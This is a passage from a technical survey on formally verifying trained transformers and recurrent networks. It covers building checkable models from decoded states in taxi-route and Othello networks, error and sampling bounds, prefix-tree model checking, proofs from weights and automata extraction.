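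The permutation experiment trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 12 even rearrangements of five objects and tested them on sequences of 36. Next-latent training improved the transformer's performance on the first 12 moves, but it still failed after that. An ordinary transformer trained on all 36 moves also failed beyond the first 12. The companion network, which took only its first vector from the transformer and then ran without it, was more than 95% accurate at 36 moves and had fewer than half as many parameters as the transformer.

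The reusable step is in the companion network, while the transformer still computes each vector from the whole prefix. A verifier could analyse the companion network as a recurrent system, but a proof about it applies to the transformer only where the two networks agree, and on this task they stop agreeing soon after 12 moves.

On the Manhattan random walks, next-latent training raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and cut the effective number of dimensions in the activations from 160 to 53. In a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the companion network drafted text for the transformer to check. The companion network was trained to look two steps ahead, but on books the transformer accepted an average of 4.9 of its drafted tokens at a time, so its steps stay useful beyond the training horizon. The transformer became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text.

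With a learned step, each small error becomes part of the input to the next step, a problem the scan avoids. Kumar and Isola (2026) observed the resulting drift in *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence*, where a transformer supplies the memory states and a recurrent network learns to move from one to the next. They reduced the drift with a second phase of training, in which the recurrent network starts from its own imperfect memories and learns to return to the transformer's.

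A recurrent design also does not guarantee that training will find the right step. In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a recurrent model gave the correct final order after 256 swaps of five objects 97.3% of the time, compared with 0.85% for a standard transformer. When the moves could be any rearrangement rather than only swaps, every model scored between 0.7% and 1.4% at that length, about the same as guessing among the 120 possible orders.

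## From decoded states to a model that can be checked

The permutation networks gave the right order after every move without using one order to compute the next. A formal model consists mainly of transitions from one state to the next, so a verifier who has only decoded states must still find the transitions and show that none is missing.

### Building the model

None of the studies described so far carries out the whole procedure. For the taxi network trained on random walks, it would go like this:

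1. Choose the variables. The intersection and the destination are the natural choice.
2. Decode them over many rides. The destination is in the prompt, and the activations at layer 18 give the intersection.
3. Record the transitions. For each move, store the decoded state before it, the move itself, the decoded state after it and the moves that the network allowed.
4. Add every transition that no argument excludes. Even if forty rides went from one intersection to the same next one, the decoder could return a different intersection on the forty-first.
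5. Check the property by searching for a reachable state in which the network allows an illegal turn, or allows the end token anywhere but at the destination.
6. Replay each counterexample by giving its moves to the network. If the network allows the illegal move, the fault is real. If it doesn't, split the state that caused the false alarm, usually by adding a variable, and return to step 2.

Engineers call this loop counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The search can find faults that the recordings don't contain, because the model joins pieces of different rides. Suppose one ride reaches an intersection after eight moves, and another reaches the same intersection after seventy and then makes an illegal turn. The model has a single state for both, so the checker reports that the illegal turn can follow the first eight moves. The network would probably turn legally in the replay,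 since most of its illegal turns come late in a ride and far from the destination. The verifier would then add the number of moves so far to the state.

A model needs another variable to predict the end token. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the activations that marks arrival at the destination. In long rides that the network generated itself, this signal was active at 93% of stops at the destination. It was active in only 13% of rides that stopped elsewhere or ran out of moves, yet the network gave the end token an average probability of 0.89 at the end of those rides. Something other than the arrival signal must also make the network stop, so a model that predicted stops from that signal alone would miss most of the wrong stops.

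Step 4 determines whether the result is a test or a proof. A model built from the recorded transitions alone can reveal faults, but proving that there are none requires a simulation relation. If the verifier cannot justify excluding any transition, the model must allow every state to lead to every other, and the checker will report violations everywhere.

### What a successful check proves

If the search finds no violation, that result by itself proves only that no run of the formal model contains an illegal turn.

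The verifier also has to show that every step of the network has a counterpart in the model, for every prefix in the intended range, before concluding that the network never allows an illegal turn. Concluding that a taxi following the network never drives the wrong way up a street requires a map that matches the streets on the day, including closures. Studying the network's activations cannot establish that the map is correct. An error in the map would carry over into the training rides, the probe's labels and the property being checked, so these would be consistent with one another even though they misrepresented Manhattan's streets.

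### How many states there are

The taxi model is easily small enough to search state by state. It has 21 million pairs of position and destination, with about 45 million transitions between them. Adding the number of moves so far, up to 99, gives about 2.1 billion states, or 458,000 for each destination.

Recording the transitions takes more work than searching them. If rides used all 45 million transitions equally often, it would take about 820 million recorded moves to see every one. Real rides use some transitions far more often than others, so the true number would be higher. Even then, the verifier would have seen many of the transitions follow only one prefix each.

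Othello has too many possible boards to enumerate. The upper bound of $3^{64} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{30}$ falls to about $6.8 \times 10^{29}$ because the four central squares are never empty, but a checker that visited a billion boards a second would need about 20 trillion years to visit that many. In chess, each square has 13 possible contents, which gives at most $13^{64} \approx 2 \times 10^{71}$ arrangements. The computer scientist John Tromp has estimated that about $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ positions are legal.

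A checker for these games has to work with formulas that each describe a set of boards. The formula "A1 is empty, B1 is yours and C1 is mine" describes $3^{61}$ arrangements, and A1 is a legal move on all of them. The rules of Othello are easy to translate into such formulas. The network is harder to translate, because the checker would have to show how it responds to every prefix that leads to any board in the set. The local rules that researchers found in Othello neurons have roughly the right form for this, although each is sometimes wrong.

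### How errors add up over a run

Suppose someone took the transition function from the street probes in the taxi network, which named the wrong next intersection in 10.8% of tests. If errors were independent, the chance that a run of 20 moves avoided them all would be

$$(1 - 0.108)^{20} \approx 0.10.$$

This calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of error, that errors don't cluster, that a run never recovers from an error and that the probe's errors are also the network's errors. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. If errors cluster on certain streets, more runs avoid errors than the calculation predicts. Without the assumption of independence, the average error rate implies only that between 0 and 89% of runs are free of errors.

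The last assumption is the least plausible, because the probes had to predict successors for intersections left out of their training. The network's position slips are a better guide. They affected 1.52% of moves in the stress test. At that rate, about 74% of 20-move runs would contain no slips if slips were independent. The network also recovers from many of them. The verifier can avoid the 10.8% by taking the transitions from the real street map, but this does not remove the slips.

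### What a sample can certify

If a network fails on a fraction $p$ of rides, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent rides is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% confidence bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand rides without a failure put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. The tester would need about three million such rides to lower that bound to one in a million.

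The bound holds only for the distribution from which the tester drew the rides. A thousand ordinary random walks, which mostly have nearby destinations, give no bound for rides of sixty moves or more. They also give no bound for an opponent who tries to make the model fail, as the adversarial chess games showed.

During refinement, a verifier who changes the decoder or adds a variable after seeing a failure has fitted the model to that sample, and needs fresh rides before quoting a bound for the new model. Small mismatch rates also add up over a run. Even if 1,000 sampled transitions all match the model, up to 0.3% of all transitions may still not match, so up to about 6% of 20-move runs could contain a mismatch.

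### Prefixes as states

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) obtained guarantees about trained GPT-2 networks by using prefixes as states instead of decoding states from the network. A prefix is always a sufficient state, and the network's own probabilities give the transitions, so there is no decoder to justify. But prefixes never recur, so the model becomes a tree that the researchers have to cut off.

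They cut a branch when its next token has a probability below 0.5%, when the whole path falls below one in 10,000, or after 20 tokens. The tree then gives an interval for the network's true probability $P_M$ of producing an output with some property. If $P_D$ is the probability of that property in the tree, and $P_{\text{low}}$ and $P_{\text{trunc}}$ are the amounts lost to improbable branches and to the length limit, then

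$$P_D \le P_M \le P_D + P_{\text{low}} + P_{\text{trunc}}.$$

The lower bound holds because every path in the tree is a real path with its real probability. The upper bound is the worst case, in which everything cut off has the property.

Their first network plans the manufacturing steps for a part, and there are only 7,840 possible parts. A version trained on 15% of them produced the reference plan for every test part. But on average, 9.3% of its probability was in branches discarded as too improbable, and these could contain almost anything. For a version trained on 70% of the parts, the average was 2.6%.

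Spieker and colleagues also checked whether each plan shapes the part before refining it and leaves finishing until last. For every version trained on at least 10% of the parts, no plan in the trees broke this order. For the version trained on 70%, the interval therefore limits the average probability of wrongly ordered plans to 2.6%, but doesn't rule them out. The version trained on 1% produced violations, and the search returned the most probable one, which begins with grinding, a finishing step.

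Five rounds of refinement, each restoring the most important cut branches, narrowed the intervals only moderately. The median loss fell from 4.8% to 3.5% in the version trained on 30% of the parts, and from 92.9% to 91.9% in the version trained on 1%.

The second network has 87 million parameters and writes molecules as strings of characters. Its trees had 13,150 states on average and 37,397 at most, and building one took about eight minutes. The researchers used RDKit, a chemistry program, to check whether the finished strings were valid. Among prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, invalid strings accounted for about two thirds of the probability of finished strings. RDKit checks only the string, so even if every string passed, that would not prove that anyone could make the molecules.

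A decoded state could make such trees much smaller. Manhattan intersections have 2.15 exits on average, so a tree of 20-move routes from one origin would have over four million branches. Merging endpoints with the same decoded position would leave at most 4,580 states. But the interval is valid only because the tree never merges two prefixes that the network treats differently. To merge prefixes by decoded position and keep the guarantee, the verifier would need a proof that the position is sufficient to determine the network's predictions, or a bound on how much those predictions differ between merged prefixes.

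### Proofs from the weights

A proof about unseen prefixes has to use the network's weights. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote such proofs for 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention layer and no MLP. The network attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next smaller one and then copies what it attends to.

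The most direct proof runs the network on all $64^4 \approx 16.8$ million inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention averages the contributions of the numbers. If the network is right on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the inputs that mix them. The shortest proofs treat the parts of the network separately and assume their errors combine in the worst possible way. In the table, $v$ is the number of possible tokens.

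| Proof | Cost grows as | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $v^5$ | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | $v^3$ | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Parts bounded separately | $v^2$ | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | $v^2$ | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | $v^2$ | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

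The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 weakens the bound by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues trace the difficulty to small errors without any known structure. When they simplified each of several matrices and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

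These proofs bound average accuracy, which is not enough to establish legal-move soundness. With a bound of 95.31%, the network might still be wrong on up to about 790,000 inputs. In this small case, a verifier could run the network on each of them, but an Othello network would leave far too many to check.

Later work has tried to automate the method. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* uses a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) bounds the error $\varepsilon_l$ after layer $l$ by

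$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference and $t_l$ is the error in describing that layer by features. If every $K_l$ were 2, an error in the first of twelve layers would grow 2,048-fold by the last. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative within single MLP layers but useless for the whole model. A new training penalty did make the features easier to reason about. With only the strongest feature kept at each neuron of one layer, the crosscoder retained 63% of its performance, compared with 10% without the penalty.

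*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead alters the network until a proof is possible. At the scale of GPT-2, the researchers removed the normalisation steps, replaced some attention heads with short programs and verified a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks. The proof covers 1,280 prompts and applies to the altered network, so anyone who wants to rely on it has to use that network rather than the original.

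### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Automata extraction doesn't require choosing a set of variables or understanding the weights. It is usually based on L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* learns an automaton using queries about whether particular sequences belong to a language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. For a trained network, the first kind of query is easy to answer by running the network on the sequence, but the second is generally intractable.

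Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximately check whether a proposed automaton matches the network by comparing it with a second automaton, which they make by dividing the network's memory into regions. They search both automata in parallel. Wherever the two disagree, they run the network to find out which is wrong, then either correct the proposed automaton or divide a region further.

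The method recovered standard test languages with up to five states in under two seconds. In a larger experiment with 54 networks trained on random languages, it recovered the exact language in 36 cases. It also exposed networks that had learned a different language from the intended one. One network for recognising simple e-mail addresses had made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but it wrongly accepted "25.net". After three minutes, the algorithm had proposed an automaton with 134 states that described this network little better than guessing would. Weiss and colleagues report that some extractions grow past 30,000 states, and that even when the two automata agree, the network may differ from both.

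Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied the method to one-layer transformers, using the activations just before the output as the memory. They tested it on seven languages that need only a handful of states each, and recovered the target machine in 19 of 21 runs. An earlier attempt, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024), first trained a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, so its automaton describes that network.

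One of their results shows that an automaton can be accepted even though it doesn't match the transformer on longer sequences. The transformers trained to track whether the number of 1s is odd worked only on short sequences, but in two of three runs the algorithm returned the correct two-state machine for the task. On the last ten positions of sequences of length 100, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers only about half the time. The search had evidently covered only sequences short enough for the transformer to handle.

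Extraction can also accurately describe a badly trained network. When Adriaensen and Maene trained transformers only on sequences that belong to the language, the extracted machines for three languages lacked the reject state. These machines matched the networks almost perfectly, although the networks did badly on the ordinary tests. Game and taxi networks also train only on legal sequences, so there is little reason to expect them to behave sensibly after an illegal move.

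The sizes reached so far are well below the 4,580 states of the taxi problem for a single destination. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out that a verifier that only queries the network may need as many queries as there are inputs. They propose converting a one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, in which transitions carry numbers. Their method fills a table with the network's output for every combination of a prefix and a suffix up to some length, and the table's rank gives the number of states needed. With the taxi's eight directions, prefixes and suffixes of up to five moves already require 1.4 billion entries, and those of up to ten moves require about $1.5 \times 10^{18}$. Agarwal and colleagues have not yet run the method on a real transformer.

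### If a simulator exists, why decode the network?

Most of the probes in this literature are trained on labels from a simulator, such as boards computed from the rules of Othello or intersections taken from a street map. But the simulator is already a formal model with exact transitions, so a verifier can check it directly. Decoding seems to add nothing if the decoded model agrees with the simulator, and the verifier will use the simulator if they disagree.

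This objection is decisive against using a network to learn about Othello or Manhattan. It is weaker when the question is about the network itself, because a proof about the rules of Othello doesn't show that a network follows them. An auditor can use the simulator as the specification and check whether the network conforms to it.

An auditor can compare the network's moves with the legal ones without reading any activations, so that check alone doesn't justify the probes. Probes are worth the trouble if they help locate faults or let the auditor merge prefixes and so cover cases that nobody has run. In the taxi network, the decoded positions have already led researchers to the weak signals behind the illegal turns. Merging prefixes would be more valuable for a proof, but it requires the decoded state to be sufficient, and in the taxi network it isn't on long rides.

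Labels from a simulator can also lead the auditor to the wrong variables. Besides Othello, Brodjian and colleagues studied a simulated world in which two discs move across a plane and the network receives only a one-dimensional image of each moment. Probes decoded the discs' positions well, but edits along the probes' directions did not move the discs in the network's predictions. A trained map from simulator states to activations did move them, apparently by writing in a rough picture of the next image rather than changing a stored position. A formal model built on the decoded positions would have misdescribed how the network predicts, even though its readings were accurate.

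Run-time monitoring is a more modest use that requires no proof about all runs. A simulator running alongside the network can already block illegal moves, so the decoded state can only add an early warning. In the taxi stress test, the decoded intersection was wrong in 54% of the illegal turns, and a monitor that compared it with the true intersection could have raised an alarm. The monitor would have missed the 24% where the decoded state was correct. It would also raise many false alarms, because most position errors are harmless.

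Often there is no simulator. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small finite-state machines from records of what language-model agents did, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. This avoids the circularity because the machines don't need labels from a simulator. But they learn only from positive examples, so a step missing from the machine may be a fault or just rare.

Features found without labels would also avoid the objection. The maze researchers found the connections with sparse autoencoders, but they still needed labels to work out which feature stood for which connection. A verifier does not always need to know what each feature stands for. The order of manufacturing steps, for example, is a property of the output tokens, so a verifier could test it on a model whose internal states are unnamed.

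The features must still be stable enough to serve as states. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) replaced single words in sentences with synonyms and compared the 20 most active features before and after. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoders, the overlap in the worst layer was 0.27, where 1 means identical sets. Some of this instability came from the network itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of such cases.

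Ladner and Althoff then used a neural network verifier to bound the autoencoder's reconstruction error over a region of activations around a sentence. Special training cut this bound by about 90% in one layer. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would stay in the top 20 throughout the region. They also had to construct a separate region for each layer, because current verifiers can't carry a region through the whole network. Their work was on ordinary language. In a game, the counterpart of a synonym is a different order of moves that leads to the same board, and a proof would require the features to stay the same across every such pair of move orders.
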